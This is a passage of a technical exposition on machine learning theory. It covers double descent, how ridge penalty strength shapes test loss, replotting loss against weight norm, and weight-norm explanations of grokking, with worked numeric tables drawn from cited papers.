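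The second example roughly doubles the chance of drawing a noisy label, from 2% to 4%. A λ large enough to limit the damage from a noisy label also shrinks the weight on the clean feature. The theorem doesn't apply, because the inputs are not Gaussian and the noise depends on the input. The rise is small and required a contrived distribution.

### Tuned penalties on image data

The theorems do not cover trained neural networks, so Nakkiran and colleagues tested the idea by experiment. They first used random features with rectified linear units on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing in ten classes. With 500 features, test error peaked as the training set grew if λ was too small, but fell steadily at the best λ, which appeared to be the same for every training set size. With 500 examples and a growing number of features, tuning λ again removed the peak.

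They then trained five-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-100, a task that produces a peak in test error without added label noise. Each network trained for a million steps with one of several strengths of weight decay. With little or no weight decay, test error showed double descent as width increased, but it fell almost steadily when each width used its best strength.

No single regularisation strength λ was best for all widths, so comparing model sizes at one fixed λ can show a peak that tuning λ for each size would have removed. This also matters for language models trained on limited text.

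### Two valleys as λ changes

When the model and data are fixed and only λ varies, the expected loss for features of equal variance is a U-shaped function of λ. Its slope has the same sign as λ − dσ²/‖β‖², so the loss falls until λ reaches its best value, dσ²/‖β‖², and rises afterwards.

An experiment on a ResNet18 had already shown double descent in λ when Yilmaz and Heckel (2022), in *Regularization-wise double descent*, set out to explain it. They use the same kind of regression as in their account of training time, with many more examples than features. Feature i has variance sᵢ and true weight βᵢ. Training minimises the average squared error instead of the sum, so λ here is 1/n of the λ in the previous formulas. The penalty multiplies each weight by a factor of about

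aᵢ = sᵢ/(sᵢ + λ),

and the excess test loss is approximately the sum over all features of

sᵢβᵢ²(1 − aᵢ)² + (σ²/n)aᵢ².

The first term is the signal lost to shrinkage, and the second is the noise that remains. Each feature's loss is U-shaped in λ, but a λ that strongly shrinks a low-variance feature has little effect on a high-variance one.

Suppose two independent directions have variances 100 and 0.01 and true weights 0.1 and 10, so each has a signal sᵢβᵢ² of 1. If σ²/n is also 1, each direction's loss is (1 − a)² + a², which is lowest, at 0.5, when a = ½.

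| λ | a, variance 100 | Loss | a, variance 0.01 | Loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| very large | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.0001 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 1.96 |
| 0.01 | 0.9999 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| near 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

As λ falls, the total loss drops to 1.50, climbs to 1.96, drops to 1.50 again and returns to 2. At λ = 1 the penalty is far too weak for the first direction, where the model keeps nearly all the noise, and far too strong for the second, where it loses nearly all the signal. Because the weight norm grows as λ falls, the loss also has two minima when plotted against the norm.

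Double descent over regularisation strength, like double descent over training time in this kind of regression, needs no interpolation threshold, but it does need variances that differ enough. With equal signals and σ²/n = 1, the loss has two valleys only if one variance is more than about 14 times the other. Reducing the noise so that σ²/n is 0.1 instead of 1 shrinks the rise between the valleys from 0.46 to about 0.0003, and the loss falls almost without interruption to about 0.19.

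The valley at large λ is deeper while σ²/n is above 1, and the valley at small λ becomes deeper once more data brings σ²/n below 1. So as n increases past σ², the best λ drops suddenly from about 100 to about 0.01, although the lowest achievable loss changes smoothly. With λ tuned for each n, test loss can therefore fall steadily as n grows, even if it has two valleys as λ varies at a fixed n.

### Separate penalties

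The cure that Yilmaz and Heckel propose is to give each feature its own penalty. They show that the best choice is

λᵢ = (σ²/n)/βᵢ².

In the example, the penalty is 100 for the first direction and 0.01 for the second. Both directions then have a = ½, and the total loss is 1.0, compared with 1.50 for the best single λ. Multiplying both penalties by a common factor moves the two U-curves together, so their sum has only one minimum.

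Rescaling the inputs so that every direction has variance 1 also removes the second valley, because a single λ then shrinks all directions equally. This rescaling reaches the best possible loss only if the directions carry equal signals, as they do here. Nakkiran and colleagues note that adjusting the penalty to the input variances in this way extends their theorem to Gaussian features of unequal variance. Unlabelled data are enough to estimate those variances, whereas Yilmaz and Heckel's rule requires knowing the true weights at least roughly.

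Wu and Xu (2020), in *On the Optimal Weighted ℓ₂ Regularization in Overparameterized Linear Regression*, find a matching rule for models with more features than examples. In many settings, the best penalty on each direction is inversely proportional to the average squared size of its true weight.

They also found that the best *single* λ can be negative in such models. This happens when the noise is low and the directions with the most variance also carry the largest weights. The minimum-norm solution already shrinks the weights, and a negative λ undoes part of that shrinkage. *Asymptotics of Ridge (less) Regression under General Source Condition* (2020) describes a related case with strong and weak features, where the best non-negative λ is zero because any positive penalty shrinks the weights on the strong features too much.

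Tuning a single λ can therefore remove a peak and still leave the loss well above the best achievable. *Beyond weak convergence of signed spectral measures* (2026) gives the exact condition under which ridge, in large regressions, does as well as any other smooth rule for shrinking directions according to their variance. When the condition fails, no λ reaches the best loss. In the two-direction example, for instance, no λ makes both values of a equal to ½.

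### Double descent in λ in neural networks

Yilmaz and Heckel trained a network with one hidden layer on data from a linear model whose feature variances decreased geometrically. Test loss showed double descent as the regularisation strength λ fell. Penalising the second layer more than the first removed the double descent and reduced the minimum test loss.

This supports the idea that different parts of a network overfit at different penalty strengths, but the linear theory doesn't prove it. One could treat the network as approximately linear near its starting weights, but Yilmaz and Heckel argue that the penalty has almost no effect where this approximation is accurate, and that the double descent must therefore come from outside that range.

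The same shape appeared in larger networks. On CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise, a five-layer convolutional network and a ResNet18 each had two valleys of similar depth in test error. In the five-layer network, the valley at smaller λ lay in the range people normally use for weight decay. That network also showed a fainter double descent on CIFAR-100 with no added label noise.

The peak in these deep networks could come from a sum of U-curves. It could also mark the interpolation threshold, as in the 2019 account based on effective model complexity, because reducing λ lets a network fit more of its training data. The test with separate penalties favours the first explanation, but that test used the small network.

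Weight decay and early stopping can both limit overfitting, but test loss follows a different curve for each. In the linear model they match exactly only if each feature's penalty depends on its variance, its step size and the stopping time. The network with one hidden layer had a double descent in λ but none over training time, while the five-layer network had both. In the five-layer network, stopping early removed the peak in λ, a well-chosen λ removed the peak over training time, and using both gave a lower error than either alone. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, gave a U-shaped curve with no second descent in the same network, and error was lowest when it switched off 40% of the units.

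### Finding the best λ in practice

In practice nobody knows the true weights or the noise level, so people usually choose λ by cross-validation, which holds back part of the training data and measures the loss on it. Stephenson, Frangella and colleagues (2021), in *Can we globally optimize cross-validation loss?*, found that this loss can also have several local minima in ridge regression with fewer features than examples, when one example is left out at a time.

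On a life-expectancy dataset with 2,938 observations and 20 features, the curve had a single valley. Reducing the features to their 15 leading principal components, a common step in data analysis, produced more than one. Subsets of a wine-quality dataset also often gave curves with more than one valley. For one subset of 50 wines, the valleys lay at very different values of λ and differed substantially in loss, so a search that started at the wrong end would have ended at the worse one.

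They had already scaled every feature to variance 1, but when features are correlated, the variance still differs between directions, and the two-valley mechanism depends on that difference. Consistent with this, they prove that cross-validation loss has a single valley in large samples if the singular values are nearly equal and a few further conditions hold, including that no single example has too much influence. The data examples are weaker evidence about test loss, since cross-validation on 50 wines gives a noisy estimate and some of its valleys may be accidents of the sample.

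## Regression results replotted against weight norm

Plotting test loss against weight norm instead of parameter count can remove the peak. In regression, though, the points usually form two separate curves, and often only one of them is U-shaped.

In the best-known example, from Stanford's *CS229 Lecture Notes*, Ma and Ng (2026) fit a linear regression to 500 training examples, using up to 1,000 random features of Fashion-MNIST images. Test error and the norm of the weights both peak at about 500 features. When they plot the error against the norm, the double descent disappears, and they describe the new curve as closer to the conventional picture. They limit the claim to "a particular linear case" and say that the peak in the norm is only part of the reason for the double descent.

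Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) supply a theory in *The φ Curve*, the published version of their study of norm as a measure of capacity. The abstract reports an abrupt change at the interpolation threshold "but no double descent behavior", and says that the classical U returns when norm replaces model size as the measure of capacity. In a seminar, Liu (2025), a co-author, explained the change of axis by saying that the same ResNet18 design can show double descent or lose it, depending on when training stops. The parameter count is the same in both cases, so it cannot fully measure capacity.

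### From a U in norm to double descent in size

Suppose that test loss depends only on the norm and follows a U, with one best value of the norm. Suppose also that the norm rises as the model grows, peaks at the threshold and then falls. The loss must then go through a double descent:

1. While the norm climbs to its best value, the loss falls.
2. While the norm climbs from there to its peak, the loss rises.
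3. As the norm comes back down towards its best value, the loss falls again.

For example, let N be the squared weight norm and let the test loss be 1 + (N − 4)². If N takes the values 2, 4, 7 and 5 as the model grows, the loss is 5, 1, 10 and 2. The same four models trace a U when loss is plotted against norm and a double descent curve when it is plotted against model size, so the two shapes are compatible.

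The argument holds only if small models start below the best norm. If they start above it, the loss rises from the beginning. The argument also has two testable consequences. First, if the norm keeps falling after it has returned to its best value, the loss must rise again (at N = 3 it is back to 2). Second, the second descent cannot go below the bottom of the U, which a smaller model has already reached.

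The MNIST experiment with random features fails the second check. The norm peaked at the threshold, as it should if the argument is right, but after the peak the test loss fell below its first minimum. Its large models therefore can't lie on the same U as the small ones.

### Two curves for the 500-feature problem

The regression problem with d = 500 features of equal variance, ‖β‖² = 10 and σ² = 1 shows exactly what happens. For such features the excess test loss of a weight vector w is its squared distance from the true weights β, and expanding the square gives

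‖w − β‖² = ‖w‖² + ‖β‖² − 2w·β.

The loss depends on the norm of w and on w·β, which measures how well the fitted weights line up with the true ones. The average of w·β is ‖β‖²n/d until the number of examples n reaches d, because the minimum-norm solution recovers a fraction n/d of the signal, and it stays at ‖β‖² after that. The average squared norm N is the average of w·β plus the variance.

| Examples n | Average w·β | Squared norm N | Excess test loss |
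|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 250 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| 342 | 6.84 | 9 | 5.32 |
| 450 | 9 | 18 | 10 |
| 550 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 11 | 1 |
| no limit | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Eliminating n gives the exact relation that Wang and colleagues derive for large n and d:

excess test loss = N − ‖β‖² when n > d,

excess test loss = √([N − (‖β‖² − σ²)]² + 4‖β‖²σ²) − σ² when d > n.

With these numbers, the formula for d > n becomes √((N − 9)² + 40) − 1. Its graph is one branch of a hyperbola, symmetric about N = 9, where the loss has its minimum of 5.32. The loss is 10 at both N = 0 and N = 18, so the plot against norm is U-shaped up to 500 examples. As n increases past 500, the norm decreases from infinity and the points follow a straight line that ends at N = 10 with no excess loss.

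In general, test loss is lowest at N = ‖β‖² − σ², so it only rises with N if the noise is as strong as the signal.

The spike at n = d disappears because the fits with enormous losses also have enormous norms, so they lie at the far right of the plot instead of in the middle. Near the threshold, almost all the loss is amplified noise, and with equal variances that noise adds the same amount to the squared norm as to the loss, so the two curves almost meet there. The vertical gap between them is 0.22 at N = 100, 1.69 at N = 20 and 4.63 at N = 11.

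Away from the threshold, fits with the same norm can have very different losses. At N = 11, a fit to about 384 examples has a loss of 5.63, and a fit to 1,000 examples has a loss of 1. By the identity above, the whole difference comes from w·β, which is 7.68 in the first case and 10 in the second. The weight vectors β and −β are a more extreme example, with the same norm but losses of 0 and 40.

Allerbo and Schön's objection to the effective number of parameters also applies here, because the squared norm includes the variance. A slide in Liu's seminar includes the line "I can define model capacity at random". The danger is that, with enough freedom to choose the axis, one can produce curves of many shapes. The weight norm, at least, was a serious measure of capacity long before double descent was named.

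### The same curves as features are added

The average loss and norm in this problem depend on n and d only through their ratio. Fixing n at 500 and adding features therefore traces the same two curves in the opposite direction. The path starts at N = 10 with no excess loss, follows the straight line outward as d approaches 500, and returns along the U. Past the bottom of the U, the norm falls towards zero and the loss rises again, as expected from the single-U argument when the norm is below its best value.

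In both sweeps the overparameterised fits form the U, and the fits with fewer features than examples form a line below it, so they have lower test loss at any norm that occurs on both curves. In the first version of their paper, Wang and colleagues state the opposite as a general finding, that overparameterised models have lower loss at the same norm. Their formulas rule this out here, because √((N − 9)² + 40) is always larger than N − 9. The finding holds in their random-feature simulations.

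### The effect of a ridge penalty

A ridge penalty keeps the norm finite and joins the two curves. With λ = 1, the ridge regression formulas give a turning point near 500 examples, where the squared norm is about 20 and the loss about 10.9. The replotted curve follows a bent version of the U to that point, then returns below the outward path.

With the best penalty, λ = 50, there is no turning point at all. Wang and colleagues show that the relation becomes

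excess test loss = ‖β‖² − N,

a straight line that falls as the norm grows. From 250 to 500 to 1,000 examples, the squared norm rises from 4.26 to 7.30 to 9.16, and the loss falls by the same amounts. On average, the remaining error β − w is then perpendicular to the fitted weights, so the squared norm and the loss add up to ‖β‖².

Tuning λ therefore removes the U in norm as well as the double descent in n. The right arm of the U consists of fits that have kept too much noise, and a well-chosen λ never produces such fits. A very heavy penalty also gives a falling curve, (‖β‖ − √N)², but for a different reason. The fit is then a shrunken copy of the true weights with hardly any noise, so a larger norm means less shrinkage.

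### Features of unequal variance

When features differ in variance, the norm is a poorer guide to the loss. For n > d, Wang and colleagues still find a straight line,

excess test loss = (N − ‖β‖²) · d / Σ(1/vᵢ),

where vᵢ is the variance of feature i. With two features of variance 100 and 0.01, the slope is about 0.02. An error in the weight on the low-variance feature adds its full square to the squared norm but only a hundredth of that to the loss, because the feature itself hardly varies. Noise can therefore inflate the norm a great deal without doing much harm.

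For d > n the relation is more complicated. The hyperbola results from equal variances. When the variances instead fall as 1/k, Wang and colleagues obtain simple formulas only for particular kinds of signal, and only as approximations near the threshold.

### Random features with a fixed training set

Random features are closer to the experiments that made double descent famous, since the training set stays fixed and new features can reveal more of the signal. Past the threshold, Wang and colleagues prove that the loss is a straight line in the squared norm:

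excess test loss = cN + constant.

The slope c solves Σ ξₖ/(ξₖ + c) = n, where the ξₖ are the variances of the underlying directions used to build the random features. Neither the slope nor the constant depends on the number of features p. The line is straight because the squared norm and the loss are each a fixed term plus a multiple of 1/(p − n).

The simulations use 100 examples, with label noise of variance 0.01 and ξₖ falling as k^(−3/2). Below the threshold, test loss follows a U-shaped curve as the norm grows. Above it, adding features lowers the norm and the loss together, along a nearly straight line beneath the U. The simulated points cluster around the predicted curves.

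A simpler case gives the same picture in round numbers. Suppose the label depends on 20 hidden variables, with total signal 10 and label noise of variance 1, and the training set has 100 examples. Each feature is a random combination of the hidden variables plus an equal amount of independent measurement noise. This resembles the problem in which Hastie and colleagues found that extra features kept lowering the loss. The general formulas in Wang and colleagues' paper then give:

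| Features p | Squared norm N | Excess test loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 20 | 2.8 | 7.98 |
| 35 | 7.2 | 7.52 |
| 60 | 19.7 | 9.07 |
| 90 | 112 | 30.2 |
| 110 | 135 | 29.8 |
| 265 | 19.7 | 2.35 |
| 1,000 | 13.6 | 0.90 |
| no limit | 12.3 | 0.58 |

The test loss shows an ordinary double descent when plotted against the number of features p. When it is plotted against the weight norm N, the models with fewer than 100 features form a shallow U with its lowest point at 35 features. The models with more than 100 features form a line with a slope of about 0.24, which lies well below the right arm of the U.

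A model with 60 features has a loss of 9.07 and one with about 265 has a loss of 2.35, though both have a squared norm of 19.7. The overparameterised model does better here because its many features average out the measurement noise. In the 500-feature problem, by contrast, extra features added no new signal, and the overparameterised fits recovered only part of the true weights.

So the order of the two branches depends on what else changes with the norm. If examples are added, the fits past the threshold have more data and lie on the lower branch. They also lie on the lower branch if informative features are added to a fixed training set, since more of the signal is then available to them. They lie on the upper branch only when the added features carry no extra signal.

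The table also shows why very large models need not get worse again. Their squared norm levels off at 12.3 and never returns to 7.2, the value at the bottom of the U. Even if it did, their loss would follow a different curve. Their final loss is 0.58, about a thirteenth of the lowest loss on the U, which would be impossible if norm alone determined the loss.

These norms depend on how the features are scaled. Wang and colleagues divide every feature by √p so that the total size of an input's features does not grow with p. Without that division, the same predictions need weights smaller by a factor of √p, and the squared norm becomes N/p, which tends to zero as p grows. A model with no features and a model with infinitely many would then both have norm zero, with losses of 10 and 0.58 respectively. The overparameterised branch would still be a straight line, but it would start at the left-hand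 edge of the plot.

These formulas have good but incomplete support. For linear regression with a small positive penalty, the first version of the paper proves that they predict the squared norm to within a relative error of roughly 1/√n. For random features, it proves such a bound only for the variance part of the norm and leaves the bias part to later work, although the formulas also hold in the limit of large n and p.

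The same version uses the formulas to restate scaling laws, which describe how test loss improves with model size and data. If the number of features grows as a power of n, and both the variances and the signal follow power laws, then the loss behaves like

C · n^(−a) · N^b,

with a at least zero and b of either sign. A larger norm can therefore go with a lower loss or a higher one, depending on how fast the model grows with the data. A plot against model size has no such ambiguity in the usual scaling laws, where larger models always have lower loss.

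### When replotting cannot remove a peak

Replotting against weight norm changes each point's horizontal position but not its loss. If the norm only rises or only falls along a sweep, the points keep their order or reverse it, so every peak and valley remains. A peak can disappear only if the norm switches between rising and falling there, so that the points before and after it cover the same range of norms.

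In the unpenalised 500-feature problem, the loss and the norm both peak at n = d, so replotting the loss against the norm folds the curve at its peak and removes the peak completely. With λ = 1, they peak within a few examples of each other, and replotting leaves almost no separate hump. If the norm had instead peaked at 700 examples, the loss peak at 500 would remain after replotting.

#### Changing the penalty

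In ridge regression the norm never turns around as λ changes. For given training inputs with singular values sᵢ, Wang and colleagues' formula for the average squared norm amounts to

N = Σ (sᵢ⁴βᵢ² + σ²sᵢ²)/(sᵢ² + λ)²,

where βᵢ is the part of the true weights along direction i. Every term falls as λ grows. A plot of loss against norm therefore has exactly as many valleys as a plot against λ. For features of equal variance that means one valley, and so a genuine U in norm at a fixed n.

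For features of very unequal variance it can mean two. The earlier example had two directions with variances 100 and 0.01, true weights 0.1 and 10, and σ²/n = 1. The norms for the same values of λ are:

| λ | Squared norm N | Excess test loss |
|---|---|---|
| very large | 0 | 2 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 1.96 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 1.50 |
| near 0 | 200 | 2 |

Both valleys remain, at squared norms of 0.005 and 50, with the peak between them near 0.04. The valleys are far apart because the low-variance direction needs a weight a hundred times larger to produce the same signal.

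The first valley in test loss is easy to miss on a linear axis. When the axis runs from 0 to 200, that valley and the peak both lie in the leftmost 0.02% of the plot, and the rest looks like a single U. A logarithmic axis shows the double descent clearly. The scale of the axis doesn't change the number of valleys, but it can hide one, so a published U-shaped curve of test loss against weight norm is more convincing if its axis also resolves the small norms.

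Varying the norm directly gives the same two valleys, because the weight vector that best fits the training data at a given norm is a ridge solution, provided that the norm is smaller than that of the unpenalised fit. This procedure is the linear counterpart of measuring the "reduced loss" in neural networks, which is the loss of the network that best fits the training data at a given weight norm. Plotting loss against weight norm does not guarantee a U, so if the reduced loss forms one, the shape must come from the network and the data.

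#### Training for longer

The norm also rises steadily when gradient descent starts from zero weights on a least-squares problem, as long as the step size is small enough. The weight along each singular direction then moves towards its final value without overshooting, so its square only grows. The model therefore passes through every smaller norm once before reaching its final norm.

The earlier training-time example had a fast feature with signal 1 and a slow feature with signal 3. Variances of 1 and 0.01 respectively, with a step size of 0.1 for both, give the learning speeds used there. The average squared norm is then 0.56 at the first minimum of the loss, 2.3 at the peak and 227 at the second minimum, and it ends at 402. Replotting the loss against the norm therefore stretches the horizontal axis but preserves the double descent.

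This result depends on where the weights start. If a single weight starts at −3 and training moves it steadily to 2, its absolute value falls from 3 to 0 and then rises to 2, so a plot of loss against norm doubles back at zero. Neural networks start from random nonzero weights, and weight decay can keep shrinking them after the network has fitted its training data. The norm may therefore rise, fall or do both during a run.

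## Neural networks trained at a fixed weight norm

When a network trains freely, its final weight norm is a by-product. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark choose the norm in advance and hold it there. They keep the architecture and the training data the same throughout and do the following:

1. Draw ordinary random starting weights and multiply them all by a factor α, so that the weight norm is α times its standard starting value.
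2. Train on the training loss alone, with no weight decay. After each step, rescale all the weights to bring the norm back to its chosen value.
3. When training has settled, record the training loss and the test loss.
4. Repeat with other values of α.

The recorded values are the reduced training loss and the reduced test loss. The search minimizes only the training loss, so the reduced test loss is the test loss of the weights that best fit the training data at that norm, which is not necessarily the lowest test loss possible at that norm.

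*Omnigrok* reports that the reduced training loss is typically L-shaped. It is high at small norms, where the network cannot fit the data, and flat near zero at larger norms. The reduced test loss is typically U-shaped, with its lowest point at a norm w_c.

### A separate U for each model size

Linear regression shows how this U fits with double descent, because ridge solutions give the exact reduced loss at every norm up to that of the unpenalised fit. In the earlier problem with 500 examples, where added features captured the signal at a diminishing rate, a model of any size predicts zero at norm zero and has a loss of 10. As the norm grows, the loss falls to a minimum and then rises until it reaches the unpenalised fit.

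| Features | Squared norm at the minimum | Loss there | Squared norm of unpenalised fit | Loss there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 2.24 | 7.76 | 6.07 | 8.87 |
| 450 | 3.82 | 6.18 | 41.2 | 36.7 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 6.76 | 6.56 | 7.67 |

Each row describes one U-shaped curve. The last column, read downwards, shows part of a double descent. Training without a penalty reaches only the right-hand end of each U, and near the interpolation threshold that end is at a large weight norm, where the loss is very high.

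Ng and Ma's replotted figure shows one model for each size, trained without a fixed norm. *Omnigrok* cites it to explain why a U in norm does not conflict with double descent. That conclusion is right, but it doesn't depend on the peak disappearing when the axis changes, because the reduced loss only compares models of the same size. The *Omnigrok* experiments vary the norm and the amount of data but not the width, so a family of U-curves across network sizes is still an inference from regression. *Omnigrok* calls the U "empirically common rather than provably universal".

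### The measured curves

The simplest experiment uses one network, the teacher, to label the data for another, the student. Both have 5 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 units and 5 outputs, for a total of about 11,200 parameters. The student is trained on 100 examples. Its training loss fell until α was about 1 and stayed near zero at larger norms, while its test loss was lowest at about α = 1. The experiment's design partly determines where that minimum falls, because the teacher has standard random weights, so at least one network with a norm near α = 1, the teacher itself, has zero test loss.

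Liu, Michaud and Tegmark trained a small fully connected network on MNIST, varying the weight norm and the number of training images. At the standard norm, training and test error were both low. At larger norms, the network still fitted its training images but made more mistakes on new ones. More training images reduced the gap between training and test error and widened the range of norms that gave a low test error. With too few images, no norm gave a low test error.

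They also found a similar gap at large norms with small training sets in networks trained to classify IMDb film reviews as positive or negative, and in networks trained on the QM9 database to predict how easily an electric field distorts a molecule.

With much more data, training error followed nearly the same U as test error, rather than an L. This happened on the full IMDb dataset and on QM9 with the larger training sets. On MNIST, too, the L and U fitted the results from small training sets better than those from large ones.

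A U-shaped training loss is a sign that the optimiser has failed. *Omnigrok* notes that the true reduced training loss should never rise with the norm, and suggests that very large starting weights make training difficult. Where training loss rises, the right arm of the test-loss curve is at least partly due to underfitting, so it cannot count as evidence that large norms cause overfitting. A transformer trained on modular addition (adding whole numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 113) had a milder form of this problem. Its training loss was L-shaped and its test loss U-shaped for α between 0.1 and 4, but training loss rose beyond that.

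### Why the norm should matter at all

Doubling the weights into a rectified linear unit and halving the weights out of it can change the network's weight norm without changing the function it computes. Using larger scaling factors can raise the norm to any higher value. Every function that such a network can compute at one norm, including functions with low test loss, can therefore also be computed at any larger norm.

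Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023) point out in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* that in many networks with L layers, multiplying all the weights by a positive constant c multiplies every output by cᴸ, so the class with the highest score stays the same. The same classifiers are therefore available at every norm, and the range of functions the network can represent cannot explain a U-shaped curve of classification error.

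The right arm must instead come from which exact fit the training procedure finds. In the three-point example from the first section, two of the many curves that fit the points exactly have a squared norm of 1.18: the quadratic, and a cubic whose x³ coefficient is 1. The quadratic's mean squared distance from the truth is 0.048, and the cubic's is 0.124. Picking the best training fit at this norm cannot decide between them, because both fit exactly. Large networks have far more exact fits, so their reduced test loss at large norms depends on the starting weights and the optimiser.

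*Omnigrok* draws the idea of a best range of norms from *The Goldilocks zone* (2018), in which Fort and Scherlis measured the curvature of the loss at random weight settings. They found that the loss curves upwards in most random directions within a thick shell of norms that includes the usual starting norm, and they named this shell the Goldilocks zone. They also trained networks on spheres of fixed norm, letting the weights move in only a few random directions. Validation accuracy was high on spheres that overlapped the zone and poor on smaller and larger ones.

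That is weaker support for a U than it seems. A network with few directions to move in may do badly because it cannot fit its training data, but the networks on the right arm of the *Omnigrok* curve fit theirs perfectly. *Deconstructing the Goldilocks Zone of Neural Network Initialization* (2024) also recreates the zone by changing only the temperature, a constant that scales the network's outputs, so the weight norm alone does not define the zone.

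*Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) offers a better explanation of the right arm of the U. A network with large starting weights can change its outputs substantially while its features hardly change. In this "lazy" regime, it behaves like a linear model on its random initial features, and it may fit the training data without learning anything useful for new examples. Smaller starting weights force the network to learn new features.

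This account can be tested directly, because multiplying the network's output by a large constant also makes training lazy. Kumar and colleagues repeated the teacher-student and MNIST experiments from *Omnigrok* with the same enlarged starting weights, changing only the output constant. A small enough constant removed the delay in test accuracy. In the teacher-student case, a larger constant lengthened the delay. A large norm is therefore only one way to produce the delay.

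### The predicted delay in grokking

The L and the U together suggest an explanation of grokking. Suppose a network starts at a norm w₀ above w_c. It soon fits the training data at a norm near w₀, where test loss is high. The training gradient is then almost zero, and weight decay of strength γ is the only force left. The norm w follows

dw/dt = −γw, so w(t) = w₀ exp(−γt).

It reaches w_c after a time

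t = ln(w₀/w_c)/γ,

where time means the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.001 and γ = 1, each step multiplies the weights by 0.999, so a network that starts at twice w_c needs about 693 steps. With γ = 0.1 it needs about 6,930. Starting at four times w_c instead of twice only doubles the delay. With γ = 0 the network never gets there. A network that starts below w_c should have no delay, because fitting the training data already requires a larger norm.

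The teacher-student experiment followed this pattern. Students that started at half the standard norm generalised quickly at every strength of weight decay. Those that started at twice the standard norm failed to generalise without weight decay, generalised late with γ = 0.03, and generalised much sooner with γ = 1. Between those two values of γ, the time to reach 95% training accuracy stayed the same, while the time to reach 95% test accuracy was inversely proportional to γ.

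In a transformer trained on modular addition, the inverse relation held over roughly a hundredfold range of γ, although runs from some random starting weights consistently took longer. On MNIST, with 1,000 images and starting weights nine times the usual size, it held only for γ between about 0.1 and 1. Stronger weight decay disrupted training. Weaker weight decay gave a shorter delay than predicted, perhaps because training itself tends to find simpler solutions.

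Holding the norm fixed is a more direct test. When Liu, Michaud and Tegmark held the transformer's weight norm at 0.8 times its standard value, training and test accuracy rose together, and the delay between them almost vanished.

*The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) provides separate data on γ from networks that learned modular addition and multiplication together. These are the average step counts for addition over three runs:

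| Weight decay γ | Steps until grokking | γ × steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 13,333 | 13,333 |
| 0.5 | 16,267 | 8,134 |
| 0.3 | 28,467 | 8,540 |
| 0.2 | 45,167 | 9,033 |
| 0.1 | 97,967 | 9,797 |
| 0 | never | – |

The last column would be constant if the delay were exactly proportional to 1/γ, and it is nearly constant for γ from 0.5 to 0.1. But the formula also implies an absolute length for the delay, and that length is badly wrong. At the learning rate of 0.001, unopposed weight decay of 0.2 would shrink the norm by a factor of more than 8,000 over 45,167 steps.

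Actual changes in norm are much smaller. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) measured the squared norm in modular arithmetic when a network had fitted its training data and again after it generalised. The squared norm fell by a factor of 7.5 to 28.5, so the norm itself fell by a factor of about 3 to 5. In the multi-task networks, something must have opposed weight decay for most of the delay before generalisation.

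A more detailed model in *Omnigrok* suggests what that is. A network that adds numbers has to learn a representation, a list of values that stands for each input number. With a random representation it needs large weights to fit the training data, and with an orderly one it needs smaller weights. Weight decay first shrinks the norm freely, until training loss begins to rise. From then on the norm can fall only as fast as the representation improves. The total time is

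t = (L + h tan θ)/(ηγ),

where t now counts steps and η is the learning rate. L is how far the logarithm of the norm must fall, h is how much the representation must improve, and θ describes how steeply the norm needed for a good fit depends on the representation. The delay is still proportional to 1/γ but can be much longer than ln(w₀/w_c)/(ηγ). More training data makes θ smaller, which matches the observation that grokking happens sooner with more data.

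This model also explains why arithmetic tasks show grokking at ordinary starting norms. The norm first rises as the network memorises with a poor representation, then later drops below its starting value.

The logarithm also has some support. Truong and colleagues derive a delay proportional to the logarithm of the norm ratio, using the norm at memorisation instead of the starting norm. In 293 training runs, the measured delays correlated with that logarithm (r = 0.91) and were roughly inversely proportional to both weight decay and learning rate, but an algorithm based on the law mispredicted the delay by 35% on average. Lyu and colleagues prove that, for smooth networks whose outputs scale with their weights in the way described above, with large starting weights and small weight decay, a sharp change occurs at a time near (ln α)/γ.

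### Is there a critical norm?

If w_c were a threshold, networks should generalise when they reach it, however they get there. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found that five networks of the same width grokked at similar norms, with a spread of about 15% around the mean. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) found that the norm was lower at generalisation than at memorisation in each of 14 runs that showed a delay. The length of the delay was related to how fast the norm fell, but hardly at all to the norm at memorisation.

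Observing a norm at the moment of grokking does not show that the network needed it. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, tested this by holding the norm of a two-layer network fixed after it had memorised modular addition. Left alone, the network grokked at a norm of about 54.6. The table gives the median number of steps at other norms:

| Norm held at | Steps until grokking |
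|---|---|
| 0.85 × 54.6 | 1,492 |
| 1.00 × 54.6 | 4,077 |
| 1.15 × 54.6 | 13,426 |
| 1.30 × 54.6 | 27,925 |

The network could generalise at every norm in this range, with no threshold, but each 15% increase in the norm roughly tripled the delay. This growth slowed at the highest norm. Rescaling the weights once and then letting the norm change freely had little effect, because the norm soon returned to its usual path.

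At 1.30 times the usual norm, no run in this experiment generalised within 20,000 steps. An experimenter who stopped there would have found near-perfect training accuracy but poor test accuracy, and would have drawn a U with a rising right arm. Longer training would have lowered that arm. For modular addition, at least part of the U in the reduced loss can therefore depend on how long each network trains.

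In the same paper, Truong and colleagues also trained transformers with LayerNorm, which brings the activity inside the network to a standard scale and so cancels most changes in the size of the weights before it. The total norm at grokking varied with the amount of data and the learning rate in these networks. Only the norm of the final output layer, which comes after the last normalisation, was nearly constant. Holding any single group of weights at a higher norm lengthened the delay by at most about a factor of two. When they removed LayerNorm, total norm again had a strong effect.

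In a network with normalisation layers, the total weight norm is a poor choice for the horizontal axis. Even without these layers, the effect of the norm depends on the task. On sparse parity, where the label depends on a few bits out of many, holding the norm high had the same effect as using weaker weight decay.

### Grokking while the norm rises

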